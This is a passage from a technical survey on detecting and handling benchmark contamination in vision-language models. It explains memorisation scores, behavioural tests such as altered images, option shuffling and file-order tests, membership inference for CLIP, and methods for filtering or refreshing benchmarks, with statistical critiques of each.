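This effect shrank as the training set grew. Jayaraman and colleagues measured the average gap between the two models in the share of objects each recovered, after 200 passes over filtered LAION data.

| Training pairs | Gap between the models |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.070 |
| 10 million | 0.034 |
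| 50 million | 0.012 |

The gap would probably be smaller for a model trained on 400 million pairs or more. Training for fewer passes also reduces the gap, but not in proportion. With 10 million pairs, it was 0.034 after 200 passes and 0.021 after 20. The models memorised a small number of pairs much more strongly than the rest, so a corpus-wide average close to zero doesn't rule out that a model has memorised a particular test image.

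Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured memorisation from the embeddings themselves. For a model $f$, they start with the cosine similarity between an image $I$ and its caption $T$. They then subtract the average similarity of $I$ to unrelated captions $t$, and of $T$ to unrelated images $i$:

$$a_f(I,T)=\cos_f(I,T)-\operatorname{mean}_t\cos_f(I,t)-\operatorname{mean}_i\cos_f(i,T)$$

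Their score, CLIPMem, is $a_f-a_g$, where $g$ is a model trained without the pair. If the caption fits the picture so well that any good model would match them, both terms are high and the score is close to zero. The score is high only if training on this particular pair raised $a_f$.

To avoid training a new model for every pair, they trained two models on about 70,000 COCO pairs each. The two training sets were the same except for 5,000 pairs. In one experiment, they shuffled the captions of 500 of these 5,000 pairs, so that each picture had the wrong text. The average score was 0.586 for the shuffled pairs and 0.440 for the others. Among unaltered pairs, those with the highest scores tended to have vague or wrong captions, or unusual pictures.

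This means the pairs a model memorises most may be the least useful for answering benchmark questions, and may have little effect on its score. A model can match "tram blocked by parked van" with the tram photograph using what it knows about trams and vans from other pictures. It can match an unrelated caption such as "Tuesday, as usual" only by memorising the pair, which doesn't help it answer what is blocking the tram.

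Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues also compared 100 passes over 70,000 COCO pairs with one pass over 7 million pairs from Flickr. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.438 and 0.425, but the researchers had divided the scores in each experiment by the difference between its highest and lowest score, so the averages don't show whether a single exposure leaves as strong a trace as 100. Some pairs did stand out even after one pass, and again many of these had captions that hardly described the picture.

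They attribute more of the memorisation to the text encoder, which averages 0.209 on a separate measure, than to the image encoder, which averages 0.168. This comparison is uncertain because elsewhere the paper gives 0.209 as the image encoder's score. The evidence from changing the captions is stronger. When they used all five COCO captions for each picture in turn instead of always the same one, the CLIPMem score fell slightly, from 0.438 to 0.423.

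Masking words had a larger effect. Jayaraman and colleagues masked a random 30% of each caption during training on 10 million pairs, which reduced the gap between their two models from 0.034 to 0.013. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%.

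## Testing a model whose training data are closed

If developers don't disclose their training data, an auditor can still test the model for behaviour that would be surprising if it had never seen the benchmark. Some of these tests need more than the model's answers. Several use log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of a text.

| Test | What the auditor compares | Access needed |
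|---|---|---|
| No image | accuracy without the images, for the model and for the language model inside it | answers from both models |
| Option shuffling | accuracy before and after moving the correct option | answers |
| Caption-word guessing | success at filling a gap in the original caption and in a paraphrase | answers |
| Altered image | accuracy on the original image and on one with a different correct answer | answers |
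| Ordering | probability of the benchmark file in its published order and in shuffled orders | log-probabilities |
| Min-K%++ | probability of a text's least expected tokens, relative to the alternatives | log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Membership inference for CLIP | similarity of an image and its caption | embeddings, and for some versions the weights |

### Answering without the image

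If a model correctly answers a question about a photograph it hasn't been shown, such as what is blocking a tram, it may have learned the answer from the benchmark. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes a way to measure this from three scores. $S_v$ is the model's accuracy with the images, $S_0$ is its accuracy on the same questions without them, and $S_t$ is the accuracy of its underlying language model before any training on images.

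$$\text{gain}=S_v-S_0\qquad\qquad\text{leakage}=\max(0,\;S_0-S_t)$$

On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the 2024 model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% without images and 44.8% with them, a difference of only 1.2 points. Its underlying language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%, and random guessing gives 22.1%. The leakage, measured as the gap between Sphinx-X-MoE's score without images and Mixtral's score, is 17.9 points. Researchers concluded that MMMU questions had probably leaked into Sphinx-X-MoE's multimodal training data.

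Some questions can be answered without the image, such as one that asks for the capital of Nebraska and another that asks for the shape of a "round dirt circle". For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and 46.2% of those in AI2D, at least six of eight language models answered correctly without pictures. Subtracting $S_t$ should correct for this, but $S_t$ depends heavily on the prompt, because language models often refuse to answer or use the wrong format. With two worked examples in the prompt, Mixtral's MMMU score rose to 35.1%. Using that score as the baseline reduces the leakage for Sphinx-X-MoE on MMMU from 17.9 to 8.5 points, and its average over six benchmarks falls from 14.2 to 5.0. These lower figures could be too low, because the examples may give Mixtral help that Sphinx-X-MoE didn't have. Still, much of the apparent leakage may only be practice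 at answering multiple-choice questions.

The same problem is worse on MMStar, which the researchers built from questions that few language models could answer without the image. Monkey-Chat had the highest leakage there, at 17.6 points, but it scored only 24.8% without images, about what guessing would give (24.6%). Its leakage is high because its language model scored 7.2%, far below chance.

Song and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by telling language models to output "I don't know" when unsure. On 1,000 MMStar questions without images, this lowered LLaMA2-7B's accuracy from 44.8% to 25.6%, and the model gave that reply 238 times. They attribute the lost correct answers to lucky guesses and the remaining correct answers to possible contamination. But 238 guesses among four options would include only about 60 correct answers, and the model lost 192. The instruction must have affected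 more than guessing, so the remaining 25.6% is hard to interpret. The other five language models they tested scored between 3.4% and 13.2%.

A high score without images can show only that the model learned from text. The test cannot detect image-only contamination, so a model that recalls an answer only when given the photograph will pass.

### Shuffled options and missing words

Song and colleagues' main tool, MM-Detect, changes a benchmark in small ways that shouldn't affect a model that understands the question. For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the options so that the correct one moves. If "a van" was option A and is now option C, a model that memorised "A" will get the question wrong.

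For captions, MM-Detect hides one noun, adjective or verb, gives the model the image and prompts it to fill the gap. It then translates the caption into Chinese and back into English, and repeats the test on this paraphrase. A model that memorised the annotator's sentence should do better on the original.

Let $n$ be the number of items, $X$ the number that the model gets right before the change but wrong after it, and $Y$ the number that go the other way. The two statistics are

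$$\Delta=\frac{Y-X}{n}\qquad\qquad\Phi=\frac{X}{n}$$

$\Delta$ is the change in the score, and a clearly negative value suggests contamination. $\Phi$ should reveal individual leaked items even when the overall score doesn't fall. When Song and colleagues planted ScienceQA's test questions in LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning data, $\Delta$ fell from about zero to between −2.1 and −3.4 points, depending on where in the data they put the questions.

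They then tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Dataset | Models with a lower score after the change | Largest drop | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, training split | 6 of 12 | −5.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | +2.5 (Qwen-VL-Chat) |
| ScienceQA, test split | 5 of 12 | −2.4 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | +1.8 (Yi-VL-6B) |
| MMStar | 3 of 12 | −1.2 (fuyu-8b) | +5.2 (Yi-VL-6B) |
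| COCO captions | 9 of 12 | −3.7 (GPT-4o) | +1.4 (VILA1.5-3B) |
| NoCaps captions | 8 of 12 | −5.1 (idefics2-8b) | +1.4 (VILA1.5-3B) |
| Vintage captions | 6 of 12 | −5.7 (Phi-3-vision) | +2.1 (GPT-4o) |

They conclude that contamination is widespread in both open and proprietary models, and they call a multiple-choice drop of as little as 0.2 points, or two answers in 1,000, minor leakage. The standard error of $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{X+Y}/n$, which readers can calculate from the published figures. For GPT-4o on COCO, 231 answers went from right to wrong and 194 from wrong to right, so the drop of 3.7 points has a standard error of 2.1 points.

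Only two of the 72 results are statistically significant drops after a Bonferroni correction. One is Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ScienceQA's training split, which developers may legitimately train on. The other is Phi-3-vision on Vintage, a dataset of artwork captions that Song and colleagues included as a recent benchmark for contrast.

The test also failed to detect ScienceQA in InternVL2's fine-tuning data, where Song and colleagues' own review had found it. The model's score changed by only −0.3 points on the training split and +0.8 on the test split, possibly because developers sometimes shuffle the options during training, which Song and colleagues acknowledge would undermine the test. Shuffling the options during the test can also raise the score of a model that prefers certain option letters, which may be why Yi-VL-6B gained 5.2 points on MMStar.

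$\Phi$ is even less informative. A model that guesses among four options has a 25% chance of being right before the shuffle and a 75% chance of being wrong after it, so its expected $\Phi$ is $0.25\times0.75$, or about 19%. On MMStar, fuyu-8b had the highest $\Phi$ of all twelve models, at 17.7%, but its accuracy was only 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

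Park and colleagues change the image instead. For the tram question, an altered picture might show the same street and tram, with a fallen tree on the rails in place of the van. A model that uses the picture should answer "a fallen tree", while one that memorised the test item may still answer "a van".

To make such a picture, they pick one of the wrong options at random as the new answer. GPT-4o then uses the question and both answers to write a detailed description of the changed scene. An image generator, Flux, draws the scene while a second network, ControlNet, keeps it close to the outlines of the original. People then remove every picture that doesn't have one clear answer. This left 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions and 495 of MMStar's 1,500. The descriptions cost less than $1.50 per 1,000 images, and each picture takes 15 to 20 seconds to generate.

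The statistic is accuracy on the altered images minus accuracy on the originals, and a negative value counts as contamination. Clean models did better on the altered images, partly because the generator tends to make the important object larger and clearer. All the models that Park and colleagues deliberately contaminated did worse on the altered images than on the originals.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | One pass over the test data | Three passes |
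|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, RealWorldQA, LoRA | +4.3 | −11.4 | −34.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMStar, LoRA | +31.5 | −8.3 | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, MMStar, language model only | +16.2 | −29.5 | −43.0 |

Park and colleagues set three requirements for a detection method. It must work without a clean model for comparison (practicality), detect contamination however the developers trained the model (reliability), and give a stronger signal when the test data appeared more often in training (consistency). They judge that only their own method meets all three.

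| Method | Practical | Reliable | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | yes | yes | yes |
| Replacing wrong options with answers to unrelated questions | yes | no | partly |
| Accuracy without the image | no | no | partly |
| Rotating the options and requiring a correct answer every time | no | partly | no |
| Swapping colour channels | no | no | no |
| Masking the image or shuffling options | no | no | no |
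| Ordering test | no | no | no |
| Completing a question from its beginning | no | no | no |
| Reproducing masked answer options | no | no | no |

Some tests failed badly on contaminated versions of LLaVA-1.5. The model's accuracy on MMStar without images should have risen with contamination, but it fell from 19.4% to 8.7% after three passes of ordinary fine-tuning. Rotating the answer options is supposed to expose memorised answers, but after three passes with LoRA, the model did slightly better with rotated options than on the original test. Replacing the wrong options with unrelated ones should help clean models much more than contaminated ones, but every contaminated version improved, so a search for falling scores found none of them.

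The altered-image test has an important weakness for web data, because most of a benchmark may be clean. Suppose that contaminated items behave as they did after three passes and all other items behave as they did in the clean model. The average change then becomes negative only when the contaminated share exceeds

$$\frac{\text{clean gain}}{\text{clean gain}+\text{contaminated drop}}$$

This share is 11% for LLaVA-1.5 on RealWorldQA, 27% for Qwen2-VL on MMStar and 66% for LLaVA-1.5 on MMStar. Ramos and colleagues used image search and found overlaps of about 2% to 11% in LAION-400M, so a model could have memorised all the overlapping items and still pass.

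The signal of contamination can be weak even when the whole benchmark is in the training data. When Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's fine-tuning data, the model's accuracy was only 1.8 points lower on the altered images than on the originals, a difference of eight questions out of 440. The clean model scored 4.3 points higher on the altered images, which strengthens the case for contamination, but the method is supposed to work without a clean model.

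Park and colleagues also ran the test on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Phi-3.5-Vision and InternVL 2.5, and all four did better on the altered images. They had assumed that the models were uncontaminated and took the result as support for the method, but contamination of a small part of the benchmark would produce the same result.

The method only works for questions that depend on the image, and it has trouble with pictures that contain text or complicated geometry. The altered version must also be no harder than the original. If the generator produced confusing pictures, a clean model would do worse on them and look contaminated.

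### The order of a benchmark file

Benchmark makers usually publish their questions in one file. If the questions are in random order, a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and so may favor the published order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) based a statistical test on this difference in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

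The simplest version of the test computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in $m$ random orders. If $b$ of the random orders are more probable than the published one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(m+1)$. With 99 random orders, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, and each additional order requires running the model over the file again.

The faster version divides the file into, say, 50 consecutive blocks and shuffles only within each block. For block $i$, it calculates

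$$s_i=\log p(\text{published order})-\operatorname{mean}_{\pi}\log p(\text{shuffled order }\pi)$$

and then uses a t-test to check whether the average of the $s_i$ is above zero. Small preferences in many blocks can add up to strong evidence.

Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on text that contained ten test sets, each repeated a known number of times. Their test did not detect the three sets that occurred once, which had p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. Detection became reliable at around four copies, and with ten or more, every p-value was below one in a billion. Oren and colleagues also tested five public language models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination.

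Unlike most behavioural tests, this one has a known false positive rate, provided that the published order of the questions is random. But many files group their questions by topic or source, and a model may assign such an order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having seen it. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 files of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the test indicated contamination on those files in a model that should have been clean.

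The test detects only copies of the benchmark file. A newspaper's copy of the tram photograph isn't followed by the next item in the benchmark, so a model trained on it learns nothing about the benchmark's order. The test can't be used on CLIP at all, because CLIP doesn't assign probabilities to text.

The same limitation may explain why the ordering test did badly in Park and colleagues' comparison. Fine-tuning normally shuffles the examples, so their contaminated models were probably never trained on the published order. For LLaVA-1.5 on RealWorldQA, the p-value stayed near 0.93 however long they trained the model. For Qwen2-VL on MMStar, the p-value was already 0.006 before they added any test data.

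### Unexpectedly probable words

Min-K%++ looks for texts in which even the surprising words don't surprise the model. It builds on Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of a text's least probable tokens. Min-K%++ first compares each token with the alternatives at the same position. As *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) explains, the score for token $x_t$ after the preceding text $x_{<t}$ is

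$$z_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The method then averages the lowest $K$% of these scores, often with $K = 20$. After "A yellow tram waits behind a white", many nouns are possible. If the model gives "van" a much higher probability than the other nouns, that is weak evidence that it was trained on the sentence.

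Researchers usually judge such methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 50%. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) reports an average AUC of 72% for the original Min-K%. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports AUCs for Min-K%++ on five model sizes. They were between 49.5% and 60.3% on text from Wikipedia, general web pages and PubMed Central, a library of medical papers, and reached 81.5% on code from GitHub.

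The method is harder to use on benchmark answers because they are so short. If the answer is "yes", the lowest-scoring 20% of its tokens is a single token. If the model assigns almost all the probability to a different word, even just "Yes" with a capital letter, $\sigma_t$ is close to zero and the score can be a very large negative number. For example, if the reference answer has a probability of one in ten million and one alternative has nearly all the rest, $z_t$ is about −3,000.

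### A control model for medical benchmarks

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, by the team whose image matches in SLAKE turned out to show different patients, also tests how models behave. It compares four models on SLAKE, PathVQA (questions about pathology images) and VQA-RAD, using an ordering test and applying Min-K%++ in two ways.

The first use subtracts the other models' median Min-K%++ score on each item from a model's own score. The researchers flagged a model if this difference was above 100 for more than 5% of the items. On SLAKE, it was above 100 for 24% of the items for both CheXagent, a specialist in chest X-rays, and LLaVA-OneVision, a general model. The second use compares the 25 highest-scoring items of each pair of models. On SLAKE, these two models had exactly the same 25, which at first seemed to indicate that both had trained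 on the same leaked questions.

The researchers then added BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions. They assume it had not seen the benchmarks, which is reasonable but not certain, since all three were already public.

| Signal | Result | BLIP-2 | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE | p = 0.0005 | p = 0.31 | yes |
| Ordering, five models on OmniMedVQA | p = 0.0028 or less | p = 1.0 | yes |
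| Ordering, LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA | p = 0.002 | p = 0.0016 | no |
| Unusually high Min-K%++ scores, SLAKE | 24% of items for two models | 20% of items | no |
| Same 25 top items, SLAKE | 25 of 25 for two models | the same 25 | no |

PathVQA's file groups questions by source, which probably explains why a model without medical training also assigned a higher probability to the file's order than to other orders. Both Min-K%++ signals collapsed because two of the four original models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, had very low scores on many yes-or-no and other closed questions. When either of the other two models was compared with the median of the remaining three, that median was therefore one of these low scores, and the difference was huge. Adding BLIP-2 gave each of these two models two high and two low scores for comparison, so the median moved halfway up and the largest difference fell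 from about 3,400 to 1,700. The researchers reproduced the effect in a simulation where no model had seen any test item, and the method still flagged 31% of the items for one model.

The surviving results are weaker evidence of contamination than they appear. Oren and colleagues gave the model the questions in sequence, so its probabilities could depend on their order. The medical study saved one score per question and then shuffled the saved scores. Those scores don't depend on which question came before, so this version can only detect a pattern along the file, such as easier questions near the start. Comparison with BLIP-2 helps rule out patterns that affect every model, but different questions may be easy for the newer models. The researchers describe their findings as circumstantial. The OmniMedVQA result also comes from a copy that contains only a training split, which developers could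 have used openly.

### Membership inference for CLIP

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Privacy researchers developed it to find out whether a model exposes personal records, and they call each method an attack. The simplest attack on CLIP computes the cosine similarity of an image and its caption and classifies them as a training pair if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a reasonable test because training raises this similarity.

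*Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) found that the excellent results reported for published attacks came mostly from telling data collections apart, which is easier than detecting whether a pair was in the training data. The usual evaluation takes training pairs from LAION-400M and non-training pairs from Conceptual Captions or COCO. These collections differ in caption style and image resolution, so an attack can succeed by recognising which collection a pair came from.

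For a fair test, Gomez trained a CLIP model on 400 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool and set aside other pairs from the same shuffled pool before training. Both sets went through the same filtering, resizing and face blurring. The table shows the AUC of each attack on models of the same size.

| Attack | Different collections | Same collection |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold | 75.9% | 51.1% |
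| Similarity averaged over altered copies of the image | 79.0% | 51.3% |
| Classifier trained on likely members and known non-members | 93.5% | 50.1% |
| Similarity with parts of the network randomly switched off | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| Loss and gradient size (Gomez's own attack) | 88.8% | 53.5% |
| Words of the caption only, without using the model | 98.4% | 50.1% |

The last row explains the others, because a classifier that saw only the captions and never queried CLIP told the collections apart almost perfectly. When both sets came from the same pool, the classifier did no better than chance, and the published attacks fell to about 51%. Gomez's own attack did slightly better, but it needs the model's weights and found only 1.75% of the training pairs at a false positive rate of 1%.

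The similarity attack also becomes less accurate as the amount of training data grows. With the same settings, it reached an AUC of 94.1% for a model trained on 4 million pairs, 62.5% for 40 million and 51.1% for 400 million. Gomez derives an upper bound on the average similarity gap between training pairs and other pairs. The bound is proportional to $T/N$ for $T$ passes over $N$ pairs, and the measured gaps followed this pattern closely.

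The derivation assumes a single update per pass, computed from all the data at once. Real training makes thousands of updates per pass, so a pair's weight in its own update depends on the batch size rather than on $N$. The $1/N$ rule is therefore better supported by the three trained models than by the proof. The rule also describes an average, so a photograph with hundreds of copies in the corpus, or a pair with a very unusual caption, could still stand out.

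### Comparing old images with new ones

If a closed model scores lower on photographs taken after its training ended than on an old benchmark, that alone doesn't show that the benchmark was in its training data. The new photographs can't have been in the training data, but they may also differ from the old ones in other ways, a problem that made the results of the attacks on CLIP misleading. They may show different products and events, come from better cameras, or have captions by different annotators. For example, if a city replaces its yellow trams with an unfamiliar design, new tram pictures may be harder whether or not the old ones were in the training data.

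Text research has the same problem. *Gap-K%* (2026) explains that WikiMIA, a common test for methods such as Min-K%, uses Wikipedia pages about events and labels them by date as training or non-training data. A method can do well on it by recognising older events. A second test, MIMIR, is much harder because it keeps the differences between training and non-training text small.

Before interpreting a gap between old and new images, an auditor should train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart without using the model under test. The auditor should do this once with the captions or questions and once with basic image features. If the classifier succeeds in either run, the sets differ in ways that could explain the gap. Subtler differences may remain even if it fails in both.

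A reference model that trained on neither set can help separate difficulty from contamination, as it can for overlap and clean subsets. Suppose the model under test scores 80% on the old images and 72% on the new ones, while the reference model scores 70% and 63%. The model under test drops 8 points and the reference model drops 7. If the new images are harder by the same amount for both models, only 1 point of the drop could be due to contamination.

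### From signs of exposure to an overlap rate

A behavioural test can show that a model has probably learned from a benchmark, but not how many test items were in the training data. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, a drop of 3 points could come from 30 memorised items, or from 300 that the model became slightly more likely to answer from memory. The test also can't detect training items that didn't affect the model's behaviour, although an overlap count would include them.

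Using a membership attack to estimate the contamination rate doesn't work well either. The correction for an imperfect image detector, $(f-c)/(r-c)$, also applies to an attack that flags a share $f$ of the items. Gomez's attack has a recall $r$ of 1.75% and a false positive rate $c$ of 1%, so the denominator is only 0.75 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 clean items, $f$ has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the estimated contamination rate has a standard error of about 42 percentage points.

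Models deliberately trained on test items could in principle be used to convert the drop that MM-Detect measures into the share of test items a model has seen. Song and colleagues trained models on 10%, 50% and 100% of their planted test items, and the drop grew with the share. But a closed model may have seen its test items at a different stage of training, a different number of times or with other text, and each of these changes the size of the drop.

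Behavioural tests are more useful alongside an overlap count from a proxy corpus. The auditor can run the altered-image test separately on the items found in the proxy and on the rest. If accuracy falls much more on the first group, the closed model probably trained on at least some of those items. Testing the groups separately also makes a small contaminated share easier to detect than it is in the benchmark average. The groups may still differ in difficulty, and the first will often be small. A 5% overlap in a 1,000-item benchmark gives a first group of 50 items, enough to detect a drop of about 20 points but not one of 5.

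## Cleaning, replacing and reporting a contaminated benchmark

Developers who know about an overlap can remove the test images from their training data before training the next model. For a model that already exists, an auditor can drop the affected items, report scores with and without them, or build new items. The best choice depends mainly on the size of the overlap and whether new scores must stay comparable with old ones.

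### Filtering the training data

Filtering the training data leaves the benchmark unchanged, so old and new scores remain comparable, but it protects only tests that the developers know about in advance. Gadre and colleagues removed copies of their own evaluation images from CommonPool. *Knowledge Transfer from Vision Foundation Models for Efficient Training* (2023) used CommonPool with other target datasets and had to search it again for copies of images from those datasets.

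Developers may also remove only some of the contamination they find. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, the developers scanned their training data for 208 benchmarks but removed matching documents only for the 18 on which they report results. Matches were rare, but anyone who tests the models on one of the other 190 benchmarks can't assume it is uncontaminated.

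The filter in *MoLE* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, checks each training example as the program draws it. It compares the image with those of five benchmarks by file hash, pixel hash and the embeddings of six views, including crops of the centre and corners. If a candidate doesn't match as a whole image, the program picks out up to 2,500 distinctive points and tests whether a single geometric transformation, such as a shift and a change of scale, lines them up. Photographs of two different trams should fail this test even if their embeddings are very close. The program replaces each discarded example with another of the same task type to keep the mix of tasks the same.

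Filtering can lower scores for more than one reason. Wiedmann and colleagues ran the copy detector SSCD on FineVision and three comparable collections, with a similarity threshold of 0.95. It flagged 1.02% of FineVision's images and 2.15% to 3.05% of the others'. When they retrained the same small model on each collection without the flagged images, its average over 11 benchmarks fell by 1.6 points for FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the others. FineVision's lead over the best of the others, which had been about five points, therefore grew.

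These drops are larger than the effects estimated for copies in LAION, which is plausible because fine-tuning data often include questions and answers. But some of the flagged images were only lookalikes, such as charts Wiedmann and colleagues show that have the same template but different numbers and scored just above their threshold. In *MONET* (2026), the same detector gave two unrelated bar charts a similarity of 0.92. A chart with different numbers doesn't reveal a test answer, but it helps a model learn to read charts, so removing it can lower a score that wasn't inflated. Wiedmann and colleagues released FineVision with the flagged images left in, because high similarity doesn't prove contamination. They also published their code and the benchmarks' embeddings so users can do their own filtering.

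### Dropping items or reporting two scores

Dropping flagged items requires no retraining, but it can remove most of the test. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which presents a Vietnamese model for matching images and captions, compared the KTVIC benchmark with the model's training data. At a threshold of 0.8, SSCD flagged 401 of KTVIC's 558 test images (71.9%). The developers had little Vietnamese data, so they kept the training set intact and removed the flagged images from the test, leaving 157.

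That left 157 images. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 4 points to about 8. Retrieval becomes easier with fewer captions to choose from, so the new score isn't comparable with published scores on all 558 images. The developers also used the 1,305 unflagged images in KTVIC's training split to get a larger test set.

When the overlap is small, it is usually better to report scores on both the full benchmark and the clean subset. The full score allows comparison with earlier work, and the clean score shows whether a conclusion depends on the flagged items. The auditor should also publish the list of flagged items so that others can score their models on the same clean subset. With an overlap like KTVIC's, new test items are better.

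### New pictures and old pictures on new pages

Photographs taken after a model's training data ended are safe to use, but search engines usually record only when a picture was uploaded or a page was published. If a newspaper reprints the tram photograph in an article about the line's closure, a search limited to the past year may return it even though it has been on Flickr for years. The auditor can check the pictures against older corpora, such as LAION-400M, and discard any matches, but this doesn't rule out copies in a private corpus.

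In *LMMs-Eval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) built a test called LiveBench from screenshots of current web pages, drawing on more than 60 news outlets and on forums such as Reddit. A screenshot of today's front page is new even if it includes an archive photograph. They argue that an evaluation can't be broad, cheap and free of contamination at once, and designed LiveBench to be cheap and uncontaminated.

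Another approach is to let users supply the pictures. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) collected votes from people who asked two anonymous models a question and chose the better answer. The website also offers random pictures from five existing datasets, but the model ranking excludes votes on these. Leaving out ties, users agreed with experts 72% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. The votes measure preference, though, and longer answers tended to win more of them. Users can also upload old pictures, and many asked about homework problems, some of which may be on the web with their solutions.

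### How MMBench-Live refreshes itself

*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automated the replacement of MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each type of task, a model examines a sample of the old items and describes what their pictures have in common. Questions about spatial relations, for example, often use maps. The program then searches Google for similar images uploaded within a one-year window. A second model checks the first ten results, and if it accepts fewer than seven, a language model rewrites the query, for up to three rounds. Other pictures come from selected websites and Flickr's stream of recent uploads.

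GPT-5 Mini and a Gemini model write a question, an answer and a plan for working out the answer from the picture. Other programs carry out the plan by finding objects, estimating depth or reading text. A language model that can't see the picture then derives an answer from their output, and the item stays only if this answer agrees with the original one.

An update takes one to two hours, costs about $30 and produces 5,900 items. In manual checks of random samples, 96.06% of the answers were correct. This implies about 230 wrong answers in the full set, so a model that made no mistakes would score about 96%.

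Liu and colleagues report that six models ranked similarly on the old and new benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. With so few models, the correlation would be 0.83 even if first and second place, third and fourth, and fifth and sixth all swapped. The ranking also depended on which models helped build the test. In the main version, which used GPT-5 Mini to describe the tasks and collect the pictures, Qwen2.5-VL came first with 83.1% and Qwen3-VL third with 80.4%. When Liu and colleagues used Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL instead, Qwen3-VL came first with 82.5% and Qwen2.5-VL third with 80.0%.

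They also tested for memorisation by comparing Qwen2.5-VL's confidence in its answers to the original questions and to paraphrases. Higher confidence on the original wording could mean that that wording was in the model's training data.

| Benchmark | Average difference in confidence |
|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.012 |
| MMBench-Live | 0.006 |
| MMBench with objects added to the pictures | 0.042 |
| MMBench with objects removed | 0.038 |
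| MMBench with the pictures extended at the edges | 0.042 |

The difference for MMBench-Live is half that for MMBench but still statistically significant. Qwen2.5-VL came out before GPT-5 Mini, so it can't have memorised the new questions. At least part of the signal must have another cause, such as slightly awkward paraphrases. The results for the edited versions also suggest another cause, because adding an object to a picture can't make a model remember a question better. Liu and colleagues describe the test as indirect evidence that can't detect leaked images. The stronger argument for MMBench-Live is that its questions are new and its pictures are recent uploads.

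### Editing existing items

The edited versions in the last three rows use a method from *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*. GPT-4V suggests objects to add or remove, and an image editor makes the change. The editor can also extend the picture beyond its edges. For the text, a language model replaces words, rephrases the whole question, or puts a relevant or irrelevant passage in front of it. Another model checks that the original answer is still correct. After five failed attempts, the program keeps the original item. People who checked samples found that about 96% of the edited images and 97% of the edited questions were consistent with the originals.

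The researchers then repeated their GPT-4 check for training captions that give away an answer, using the edited questions. The table shows the results for LAION-100M as percentages of the items whose image the search had already flagged, not of the whole benchmark.

| Question | SEEDBench | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 65.3% | 85.7% | 95.7% |
| words replaced | 52.0% | 78.5% | 85.4% |
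| rephrased | 44.6% | 72.4% | 83.4% |
| relevant text added | 42.9% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| irrelevant text added | 40.2% | 69.9% | 55.3% |

The rates also fell for the other two corpora, but this is weak evidence that the edits remove contamination. A training caption that mentions a tiled kitchen floor answers a question about the floor whether the question says "kitchen" or "cookroom", one of the actual replacements. The edits keep the answer the same, so a caption that gave it away before still does. GPT-4 may just have detected the connection less often. Rewording does help against a model that memorised only the exact question, although Park and colleagues found that training on paraphrases can also raise scores on the originals.

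Edited images have a similar weakness. On MMBench, pictures with an added object had an average similarity of 0.815 to their originals, below the study's threshold of 0.9. A search for copies would therefore miss many of them, but a model might still recognise the scene. If the editor adds a bicycle to the tram photograph, the correct answer is still "a van", so a model that memorised this answer would be marked correct. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the correct answer.

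The edits also change how hard the items are. The researchers label each edit as easy or hard, and models score higher on the easy edits than on the hard ones. In the table, the hard version adds objects and irrelevant text, and the easy version removes objects and adds a helpful description.

| Model, on MMBench | Hard version | Original | Easy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 73.8% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
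| InternVL-2 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 85.3% | 86.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 82.4% | 85.2% |

Both versions change the picture and the question, so both should weaken any advantage from memorisation. Yet all four models did better on the easy version than on the original. A lower score on the hard version is therefore evidence of contamination only if the score of a comparable model that never saw the originals falls by less.

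### Leaks through fine-tuning data

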